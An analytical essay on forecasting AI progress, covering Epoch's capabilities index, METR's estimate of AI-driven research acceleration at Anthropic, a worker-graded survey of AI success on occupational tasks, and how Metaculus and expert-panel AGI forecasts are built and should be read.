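probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>)

θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. With *a* = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and a model two units above it has 88%. A computer searches for the values that best match all the recorded answers. Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

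The size of a point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability than 130. Scores are also uncertain by several points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That range equals about half a year of progress at the current pace.

The current pace is 14 points a year. Epoch AI dates this pace from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. At that rate, the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would take 40 months, compared with 17 months at 14 points a year.

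The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. In an earlier fit, Epoch dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and found that progress was 90% faster afterward.

For the 2026 report, Epoch AI tested whether progress had really sped up by fitting eight curves to each of four measures of ability. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. On three of the measures, including the ECI, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test doesn't establish a precise growth rate or show whether progress is still speeding up.

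The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a speed-up. But the other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may have sped up less or not at all, so the ECI may be weaker evidence for a forecast about [the wider range of office work].

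The change did not show up in training compute. Epoch's fitted trend for frontier language models stayed near 5× a year throughout, and compute growth from one record-setting model to the next even slowed after mid-2025. If a forecaster in early 2024 had projected compute correctly and assumed that its relationship to capability would stay the same, they would have predicted less than half of the later progress on the ECI.

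A fixed algorithmic factor wouldn't have helped. If effective compute grew 15× a year before reasoning models and produced 6 ECI points a year, each factor of ten produced about 5 points. At that rate, 14 points a year would need effective compute to grow about 550× a year. With training compute growing 5× a year, methods would have to improve about 110× a year. It is more plausible that reasoning training changed the number of points gained per factor of ten, at least for the kinds of problem in the benchmarks.

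### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

A second acceleration may be under way. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data. It also draws on about fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

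METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That period includes the first year of reasoning models, so this speed-up would be on top of the one Epoch found. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3× or 3×, and limited the conclusion to well-specified tasks.

The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

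The 1.4 figure is more relevant to a forecast about the whole field. It also fits better with Epoch's dashboard, which in November 2026 still described the ECI frontier as a straight line since September 2024. A modest increase in slope over the last year would be hard to see in a two-year trend, but a doubling should be starting to show.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. In his article on the early signs of a speed-up, Todd had suggested that one strong result might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which the developer couldn't have sustained. METR guessed that AI itself had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it called this judgement very uncertain. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

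Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that the benchmarks behind the index are getting too easy for the newest models.

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would require AI to keep speeding up its own development at an increasing rate, and we can't tell whether it will from a single year of faster gains in benchmark scores.

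Tadepalli (2026) raises a more specific objection to the 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that the compute used for experiments matters as well as training compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing them. In Tadepalli's model, the rate of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by R&D compute to the power 0.45. With R&D compute unchanged, doubling the rate of progress would take 3.5 times as much labour, whether from people or from AI. If R&D compute also doubles, labour only has to double. Allowing for growth in R&D compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

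If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips could still slow Anthropic down, even though larger training runs weren't what sped it up.

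## Projecting success on workplace tasks

An ECI score doesn't show what share of office work AI can do. FutureTech's most direct forecast of what AI will be able to do relies on workers' grades rather than compute or benchmarks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers to grade AI answers to tasks from their own occupations, then extrapolated the trend in the grades. They published preliminary results in spring 2026 and a larger version in July, which projects that by 2030 language models will complete most text-based work tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time.

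The title refers to two ways AI could improve at workplace tasks. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, but only on a narrow set of tasks at a time. In a rising tide, success improves gradually on almost all tasks at once. To tell the two apart, the team measured how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, a better model mainly helps with tasks near the length where models go from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, whereas if it falls gently, a better model helps with short and long tasks alike.

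### How workers graded the answers

The tasks come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into 18,786 task statements. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of about 150 words each, and checked that each contained the necessary information and needed only a text answer. One five-minute example is to prepare three restaurant bills with happy-hour discounts and two tax rates, and a one-week example is to design a nine-month leadership programme at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

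The team collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. It recruited graders in the US through Prolific, an online survey platform, and required them to have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each grader confirmed that the example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and graded five answers without knowing that AI had written them. For the July version, the team discarded and replaced about 43% of the data it first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible time estimates and similar problems.

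Graders scored answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would judge them. A 1 means the work would have to be redone from scratch. A 7 means the answer is "minimally sufficient", or just good enough to use without edits. An 8 means average quality for a human worker, and a 9 means superior quality. In the main results, a score of 7 or above counts as success, and 60% of answers met that threshold in both versions.

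GPT-5 wrote and screened tasks that it and the other tested models then had to answer. This may have made the tasks easier for language models than ordinary work. The graders saw no human answers, so the study can't show how often they would have accepted a competent colleague's work. If they would have rejected one human answer in ten, a model with a 90% success rate would already match people.

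### From grades to a forecast

The team fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of success, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of success. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and 100% would need infinite log-odds. For the leading models of each quarter, the July fit is:

log-odds = 0.438 − 0.308 × log<sub>10</sub>(task length in minutes) + 0.411 × (model's release date, in years since January 2023)

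A task ten times as long has log-odds 0.308 lower. A model released a year later has log-odds 0.411 higher, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. For a task that takes a person 90 minutes:

- a model released in mid-May 2024 has log-odds of 0.438 − 0.602 + 0.563 = 0.40, or 60% success
- a model released in mid-August 2025 has log-odds of 0.91, or 71%
- a model released at the start of 2030 would have log-odds of 2.71, or 94%

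For that last model, the equation gives 96% on a six-minute task and 89% on one that takes 120 hours.

The equation assumes that newer models improve by the same amount, in log-odds, at every task length. The team tested this by letting the slope vary over time and found no significant change. By contrast, larger models did much better than small ones on short tasks but only modestly better on long ones.

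The projection takes a trend measured over about five quarters and extends it by more than four years. Mertens and colleagues call it an upper bound, because growth in compute and algorithmic progress may slow. I think "upper bound" is too strong, given the signs that progress on benchmarks has sped up. A forecaster could check the trend now, because the newest models in the study are more than a year old. For a model released in December 2026, the trend implies 81% success on 90-minute tasks.

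### What changed between spring and July

| | Spring version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| O\*NET tasks | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Graded answers | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in length, all models | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| The same, leading models | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Yearly rise in log-odds, leading models | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Time for the failure rate to halve | 2.4 to 3.2 years | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
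| Time for feasible task length to double | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projected success on most tasks | 80% to 95% by 2029 | 88% to 97% by 2030 |

The July projection is higher than the spring one mainly because it is for a year later. For a 90-minute task, the spring equation gives 89% at the start of 2029 and 92% at the start of 2030, while the July equation gives 94% at the start of 2030. About two-thirds of the increase therefore comes from the extra year, and a third from new estimates.

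The team's two descriptions of past performance differ more than the underlying data. In spring, the team reported that models in the second quarter of 2024 had about a 50% success rate on tasks of three to four hours. In July, it reported roughly 60% on tasks of 1.5 hours. Both equations give 60% for a 90-minute task at that date, but the spring equation falls to 50% only at nine hours or more, and the July equation only at about 30 hours. Because the curves are so flat, a difference of a few percentage points in success rate corresponds to a several-fold difference in task length.

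The doubling time has the same weakness. It equals the slope times log<sub>10</sub> 2, divided by the yearly rise in log-odds, so a flatter curve shortens it even if models improve no faster. With the spring slope and the July rate of improvement, the doubling time would have been 3.4 months, so most of the drop from 3.8 to 2.7 months came from the flatter slope. At the "superior" grade, the July doubling time is only 1.6 months, although the failure rate falls more slowly at that grade than at the "minimally sufficient" grade. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by changes in success rates, and forecasters should too.

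More data also changed some results for individual job families, O\*NET's broad groups of occupations. In spring, personal care and service had by far the steepest slope, at 0.93 per tenfold increase in length. With more than three times as many answers, that slope fell to 0.39. Success fell significantly with task length in 11 of the 22 job families in July, up from six in spring. Average success in July ranged from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair.

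### Why METR finds a steeper drop

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Models work on them as agents, taking many steps with software tools, and computer programs check most of the results. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on these tasks is about 0.6 per doubling of task length, or 2.0 per tenfold increase. FutureTech got 1.08 when it fitted its own equation to METR's data, probably because it pooled models of very different ability.

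The table shows the success rate each slope implies when a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length attempts tasks ten times as long.

| Source of the slope | Fall in log-odds | Success on the longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FutureTech's survey, July | 0.27 | 53% |
| METR's data, fitted by FutureTech | 1.08 | 34% |
| METR's average for individual models | 2.0 | 17% |

METR considers time horizons meaningless for a benchmark when most models' slopes on it are below 0.25 per doubling. FutureTech's July slope is only 0.08 per doubling. Comparing the three-hour time horizon FutureTech reported for mid-2024 with METR's 8 to 15 minutes therefore reveals little about which tasks are harder.

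FutureTech found that METR's curve isn't steeper just because METR includes tasks lasting only seconds, which models almost always complete. Removing the shortest tasks reduced METR's slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Pooling different models doesn't explain FutureTech's flat curve, because most of the models it tested have flat curves individually.

#### Errors in task length

FutureTech's graders estimated how long each task would take, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. Errors in these estimates flatten a slope by mixing short tasks with long ones. FutureTech simulated this effect and found that the estimates would have to be off by a median factor of 5.5 to flatten a slope of 1.08 to 0.27, which it considers implausible.

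That simulation probably overestimates how large the errors would need to be. It treats the reported lengths as exact and adds errors to them, so the simulated lengths vary far more than those graders gave. If the reported lengths already contain the errors, a rough calculation suggests that a median error of about 2.4× would be enough.

Errors close to that size are plausible. METR (2026) found that 80% of its staff's estimates were within 4× of the true length, which implies a median error of about 2×. Errors of that size would make a true slope of about 0.5 look like 0.27. METR's data has a similar problem for long tasks, since METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

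#### Different kinds of task

Mertens and colleagues think the choice of tasks may matter more. METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers and many steps that depend on each other, so one mistake can ruin the result. In FutureTech's theoretical model, the slope is steeper when longer tasks contain more of these dependent steps.

Subject matter is a weak explanation, though. Computer and mathematical jobs are the closest to METR's tasks, but their slope in FutureTech's July data is only 0.29. The text-only format may matter more. A week's work on a leadership programme would include meetings, research and revisions, but the model only had to write a plausible plan in 700 words. The restaurant bills take only five minutes, but each has one correct total, and one model got two of them wrong because it didn't halve the price of the calamari.

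The tasks within each job family also vary widely. Epoch AI points out that AI could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read, while the best systems scored a little over 40% on simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes. Averaging over such different tasks produces a flat curve even if success on each kind of task falls steeply with length.

Suppose each kind of task has METR's slope of 2.0, but the length at which models reach 50% success varies between kinds with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The slope for all tasks together would then be about 0.8. If the task lengths also contained errors as large as those METR found, the slope would fall to about 0.4, or to 0.3 with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Errors in length and differences between kinds of task could therefore explain most of the disagreement,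 without either team having made a serious mistake.

This possibility weakens FutureTech's reassurance to workers. Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that gradual change leaves "a window to adapt". A flat average suggests that AI won't suddenly master a large share of all office work, but it could still go quickly from failing to succeeding at individual tasks, at a different time for each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third.

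#### Grading standards

Stricter grading lowers FutureTech's curve but doesn't make it steeper. In the spring data, the slope was 0.31 for minimally sufficient answers, 0.30 for average quality and 0.23 for superior quality. But this comparison doesn't account for mistakes the graders missed. People who only read an answer may overlook more mistakes in a complex plan than in a restaurant bill, which would flatten the curve at every quality level.

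METR's automated tests can be too lenient as well. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined AI-written code for 18 real software tasks. The code often worked but wasn't ready to use, because it lacked tests or was poorly written. METR (2026) later asked software project maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, and many weren't good enough to accept. Switching from automated to human grading would therefore probably lower the success rates METR measures, but neither study shows how it would affect the slope.

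#### METR's position

"Crashing wave" is FutureTech's own description of METR's results. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and has found tasks, such as answering questions about videos, where length hardly affects success. The headline of MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) therefore overstates the survey's findings. The survey shows that METR's steep curve doesn't describe average success on short written answers, but it didn't repeat METR's measurements on software.

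METR is also cautious about individual figures and puts more weight on the long-run trend, in which horizons have doubled every six to seven months. For example, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR's data is more relevant to forecasts about software agents, while FutureTech's is more relevant to written work that someone can specify fully in a prompt.

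### Quality, reliability and missing tasks

The 88% to 97% range is for minimally sufficient work. The July projection for 2030 falls to 85% to 96% for work of average quality and 78% to 91% for work of superior quality. The team suggests that near-perfect success at average quality could come by 2035, but is much less certain of this.

For many tasks, 94% success isn't enough for a firm to stop checking the work. METR notes that some tasks need at least 98% success before they are worth automating, particularly when mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Under FutureTech's equation, success on a 90-minute task reaches 98% only in late 2032, almost three years after it reaches 94%. That date depends on the far end of the curve, which the data does little to constrain.

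The projection also leaves out a lot of work. GPT-4's screening removed 7,018 O\*NET tasks, or 37%, many of them physical. The examples of the remaining tasks exclude opening and editing files, using other software, and going back and forth with colleagues or customers. Current AI agents can do some of this, but the survey didn't test it. FutureTech's press release mentions findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, which require much more than a single written answer.

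### From capability to adoption

Mertens also told Murray that the success rates don't show what share of tasks firms can or should automate today. In the study, the models received all the information they needed, but a firm has to collect that information from its own systems, sometimes under legal restrictions, and pay to connect the model to those systems. Mertens and colleagues expect these "last-mile" costs to hold back smaller firms in particular.

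Checking the AI's work also costs money. Suppose a task takes a person 90 minutes, checking the AI's answer takes 15 minutes, and the person redoes the task whenever the answer fails. At a 60% success rate, the average time per task is 15 + 0.4 × 90 = 51 minutes. At 94%, it is about 20 minutes, 15 of which are spent checking. Raising the success rate further saves little time until the firm trusts the model enough to check less.

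An earlier FutureTech study shows how large the gap between capability and adoption can be. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues estimated what it would cost US firms to use computer vision for visual tasks such as inspecting products. At the prices of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages firms paid for such work. In one example, a small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, and they spend 6% of their time checking food quality by eye. Automating all of this checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to build and run.

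The 23% doesn't apply directly to language models. Firms usually had to train a vision system for each use, whereas one language model can handle many kinds of written work with little or no extra training. Svanberg and colleagues expected faster adoption if costs fell quickly or if suppliers could spread them over many customers, and both have happened with language models. Firms still have to pay to connect a model to their data and check its work, and small firms have fewer tasks to spread that cost over.

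A forecast of automation needs separate estimates of when firms will find it worth paying for and how long they will take to install it. FutureTech's projection includes neither, so reading 94% success in 2030 as 94% of office tasks automated by then would greatly overstate what the survey supports.

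## Reading a Metaculus forecast of AGI

Metaculus publishes two of the most quoted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which compute trends and workers' grades don't provide. On 6 December 2026, its forecasters put the first "general AI system" at 15 April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. To interpret that date, a reader needs to know how the site calculates it, how much probability the forecast puts on dates far from it, and what would count as a general AI system.

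### From many curves to one date

To forecast a date on Metaculus, a user draws a curve over a timeline. The curve is higher at dates the user considers more likely. Sliders move its peak and change its shape. Users can combine up to five curves with different weights, for example to forecast that AGI will come either soon or after a long delay.

Metaculus combines users' date forecasts by averaging, for each date, the chances they give that the event will have happened by then. Suppose three users with equal weight put the chance of AGI by the start of 2031 at 80%, 60% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the start of 2031 is the community's median date. A yes-or-no question would show the median of the three chances, 60%, so a few strong sceptics affect a date forecast more than a yes-or-no forecast.

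Metaculus has given newer forecasts much more weight than older ones. It has numbered the forecasts on a question from oldest to newest and given forecast number *n* a weight proportional to *e*<sup>√*n*</sup>. The page for the general AI question shows 1.9k forecasters. With 1,900 forecasts, the newest 60 would have about half the total weight and the newest 190 about 90%, so a few dozen active users could move the published date.

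Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. This has almost no effect on the general AI question, which runs from August 2020 to December 2199, because 10% of its lifetime is about 18 years.

### What the median leaves out

Suppose a forecaster thinks each of nine years is equally likely. (A year can appear twice if it is twice as likely.)

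- Forecast A: 2027, 2028, 2029, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2031, 2032, 2033
- Forecast B: 2027, 2028, 2029, 2029, 2030, 2033, 2038, 2050, 2090

Forecasts A and B both have a median of 2030, but the mean is 2030 for A and 2039 for B. Under B, there is a one in three chance that AGI comes after 2035, while under A there is none. Someone planning a ten-year research programme would want to know which forecast they were reading.

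Metaculus's AGI forecasts look like B. In February 2025, the median forecast for general AI was April 2030. The lower quartile was three and a half years earlier and the upper quartile was eight years later. Forecasters put 1.7% of the probability beyond 2199.

The interface can produce part of a forecast's long tail. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) examined six Metaculus questions about the 2022 outbreak. When users entered forecasts on a logarithmic scale, their curves looked reasonable on screen but had a long right-hand tail once converted to ordinary numbers. Users may not have intended this tail, though it happened to improve their scores because the outbreak was larger than most of them expected.

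The mpox study also found that users couldn't give any range of values a probability of zero. A week before one question resolved, Canada had already counted 260 cases, yet the combined forecast still gave a 10% chance that the final total would be 38 or lower.

In late October 2026, Metaculus put the lower quartile for "weakly general AI" at 23 September 2026, so more than a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some of this probably came from old forecasts that nobody had updated. But a user who thinks an existing model already meets the criteria can reasonably put probability on past dates, because a date question resolves to the day the criteria were met, even if Metaculus establishes this later.

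A reader who is sure that nothing has qualified yet should remove the probability assigned to past dates and rescale the rest. In the October 2026 forecast for weakly general AI, this moves the median from September 2027 to roughly the second half of 2028.

### The "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), often cited as question 3479, asks for a single system that can do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person could do easily:

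- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
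- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of real-time play

The system must also be "unified", which is meant to rule out a bundle of separate programs, each built for one task. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or name objects while playing the game.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote in February 2026 that only the Atari game remained. He credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test. This informal tally combines three models, whereas the question requires one system to pass every test. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is also hard to meet for any developer that trains on much of the public web. Still, few people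 would now argue that current AI lacks general ability because it can't resolve pronouns or do school mathematics.

#### The Turing test

The Loebner Prize was a now-discontinued contest in which chatbots tried to convince judges they were human. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four conditions, because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the system fail.

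The difficulty of this condition depends on the judges. Metaculus administrators noted that judges in past contests had asked Winograd-style questions, so they read the condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Under that reading, fooling casual users for a few minutes would not be enough.

A well-informed judge can easily win by asking for something that breaks the developer's rules and checking for a refusal, because developers train their models to refuse such requests. A model can fail this way however intelligent it is. A developer could train a version that doesn't refuse, but would have little commercial reason to.

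#### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari condition may also keep the question from resolving for incidental reasons. Soon after GPT-4 came out, Andy Matuschak wrote that a specially tuned version could probably meet the other three conditions. He was unsure about the Atari game mainly because the model produced output too slowly for real-time play, which he thought a dedicated machine might solve.

The game runs in real time, so a model that takes two seconds to choose each move can pick the right one too late to avoid an enemy. Faster hardware or a smaller model would help without making the system more general. Someone also has to run the test, keep to the 100-hour limit and publish the result.

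One trader also bet against Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" rule. When that market opened, the median forecast on Metaculus was 18 October 2025, but the Metaculus question was still open after that date.

The criteria could also let the question resolve too early. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* describes a developer fine-tuning a model such as GPT-5 on SAT problems, Winograd questions and the game. A single network would have all these skills and could explain its answers, so it might well count as unified. Yet the extra training could make it worse at everything else.

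The median for weakly general AI is therefore partly a forecast of whether anyone will build and test a system to meet the question's criteria, and of how strictly Metaculus's administrators, who alone can resolve the question, will apply them. It is also unclear how many forecasters have read the criteria closely and how many are forecasting "AGI" as they understand the word.

### The "general AI" question

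Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set a higher bar. This is question 5121, and its four conditions only have to be achievable by at least some humans:

| Condition | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that can include text, images and audio | No accepted pass |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions when connected to suitable robot hardware | No accepted demonstration |
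| Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Leading models have passed 90% since 2024 |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but developers now report scores on harder tests |

One demonstration is enough for the first two. The system must again be unified, so a language model that passes the exams and a separate robot that builds the car would not count.

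The criteria have changed since the question opened. The text copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* also required at least 75% in every MMLU subject. The copy that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* saved on 26 February 2026 no longer includes that rule. The change makes the criteria slightly easier to meet, so older and newer medians don't refer to exactly the same event. The difference probably matters little, because the Turing test and the car are the harder conditions.

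Manifold's copy gives three ways to resolve the question, whichever comes first:

1. someone demonstrates a system that meets all the conditions
2. the developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them
3. a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decides by majority vote

The second route lets a company settle the question with an announcement, if Metaculus finds it credible. The third lets three people decide that a system is close enough. A careful forecaster should assign some probability to both.

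The model car test sets this question apart from most discussions of AGI. A system that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would not qualify, even though it might transform the economy. A system could also pass all four tests and still be unable to run a project for a month. The question could therefore resolve well before or well after the arrival of the kind of AI that most readers have in mind.

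Another Metaculus question hints at how much the car might matter. In October 2026, forecasters expected superintelligent AI 28 months after weak AGI, with quartiles of about 8 and 117 months. Added to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Adding medians isn't strictly valid, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. Still, the forecasts make some sense together if robots are slow to catch up, but very little if "general AI" is supposed to be a step on the way to superintelligence.

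### How the medians have moved

The values for 2020 to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The February 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki, and the March figure comes from its *Metaculus AGI Question*. The rest come from Metaculus's own pages. Quartiles are in brackets where available.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
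|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open |
| 2022 | Oct 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 |
| Jan 2025 | Dec 2026 (Sep 2025 to Oct 2029) | – |
| Feb 2025 | – | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 to Apr 2038) |
| Jul 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 to May 2030) | – |
| Sep 2025 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 to May 2030) | – |
| Oct 2025 | Aug 2027 (Mar 2026 to Mar 2031) | Oct 2033 |
| Feb 2026 | – | Apr 2033 |
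| Mar 2026 | – | Sep 2032 |
| Jun 2026 | Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 to Jun 2041) |
| Oct 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 to Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |
| Dec 2026 | – | Apr 2030 |

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the median forecast for general AI moved about 26 years closer. The Decoder attributes this to advances in language models. The group of forecasters had also changed, with the question on weakly general AI going from about 20 people at the start to 747 by then.

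Since early 2025, the median date for general AI has moved three and a half years later and then back to within two weeks of where it was in February 2025. Because time has passed, the median wait has still fallen from just over five years to less than three and a half.

#### Delays caused by the passing of time

The median forecast date can move later without anyone losing confidence in AI. In January 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was December 2026, 23 months away. By June 2026, it had moved to June 2028, 24 months away, so the forecast date seems to keep receding as time passes.

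But a consistent forecaster should expect the median to move somewhat later as time passes without AGI. The January 2025 forecast put roughly 40% of its probability on dates before June 2026. If those dates pass without AGI, the remaining 60% has to be rescaled to 100%, which puts the median around the start of 2029. The actual June 2026 median was about half a year earlier, so forecasters had, if anything, come to expect slightly faster progress.

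The same calculation doesn't fully explain the shift in the general AI forecast. Eight months without AGI would have pushed its February 2025 median later by at most a year and a half, but it moved by three and a half years. The rest must have come from changes in forecasters' opinions or in who participated. About 300 people joined the question in those eight months. Under the weighting formula, the newest 300 of 1,800 forecasts would have about 98% of the weight, so the newcomers alone could have caused much of the shift.

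#### What the reversals say about reliability

The median exaggerates these swings because the combined curve is so flat around its middle. The probability of the event by a fixed date is often a better measure. Interpolating between the quartiles gives a chance of general AI by the end of 2030 of about 52% in February 2025, 36% in June 2026 and 51% in October 2026. The rise of 15 percentage points between June and October 2026 is large, but much less dramatic than saying that the median moved two years closer in four months.

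Every general AI median since February 2025 has also been well inside the interquartile range published that month, 2026 to 2038. Anyone who had quoted that range with even odds would have had little reason to revise it, while people who had quoted only "2030" would have had to change their date.

The reversals show that the median is a poor basis for decisions that depend on a year or two. A plan that works if AGI arrives in 2030 but not in 2033 would have looked right, then wrong, then right again within 22 months. Readers also can't treat a recent move as a trend. Extrapolating the drift of 2025 would have put the median in the late 2030s by now.

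Moving the median back to 2033 may have been a mistake. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that AI had progressed faster than almost everyone expected. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. Metaculus's general AI median was in 2032 or 2033 for much of that period. But neither AGI question has resolved, so nobody can yet say which median was closest.

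Forecasters read Epoch's charts and each other's work. Metaculus's list of key factors for the general AI question includes a November 2026 blog post predicting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. If many users changed their forecasts after reading it, the Community Prediction partly reflects that post.

Users also gain little from updating their forecasts carefully. Under Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast scores zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close. If general AI arrived in 2030, about 95% of the question's lifetime would score zero.

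### An expert panel with a stricter definition

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives very different dates. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the median expert date for AGI was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

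Even 2050 understates the gap. Panellists first gave the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the median was 80%. They then gave a date assuming that it did. To compare this with Metaculus, the dated part has to be multiplied by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

On this rough calculation, the experts' overall median is about 2057. Metaculus's June 2026 forecast gives around a 70% chance of general AI by 2039, compared with LEAP's 20%.

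LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The question also resolves only when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists, which could delay resolution.

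This is much more demanding than passing two exams, holding a conversation and assembling a model car. A single profession that is hard to automate could delay it for years. It is easier in one respect, since it doesn't require robotics.

The definition of AGI can shift a forecast by years, even among forecasters on the same site. Metaculus's median date for general AI was more than four and a half years later than its median for weakly general AI in June 2026, and just over three years later in October. LEAP's definition demands more in office work than the general AI question does, and this difference is larger than the one between the two Metaculus questions. It would not be surprising if wording alone made a forecast under LEAP's definition another ten years or more later.

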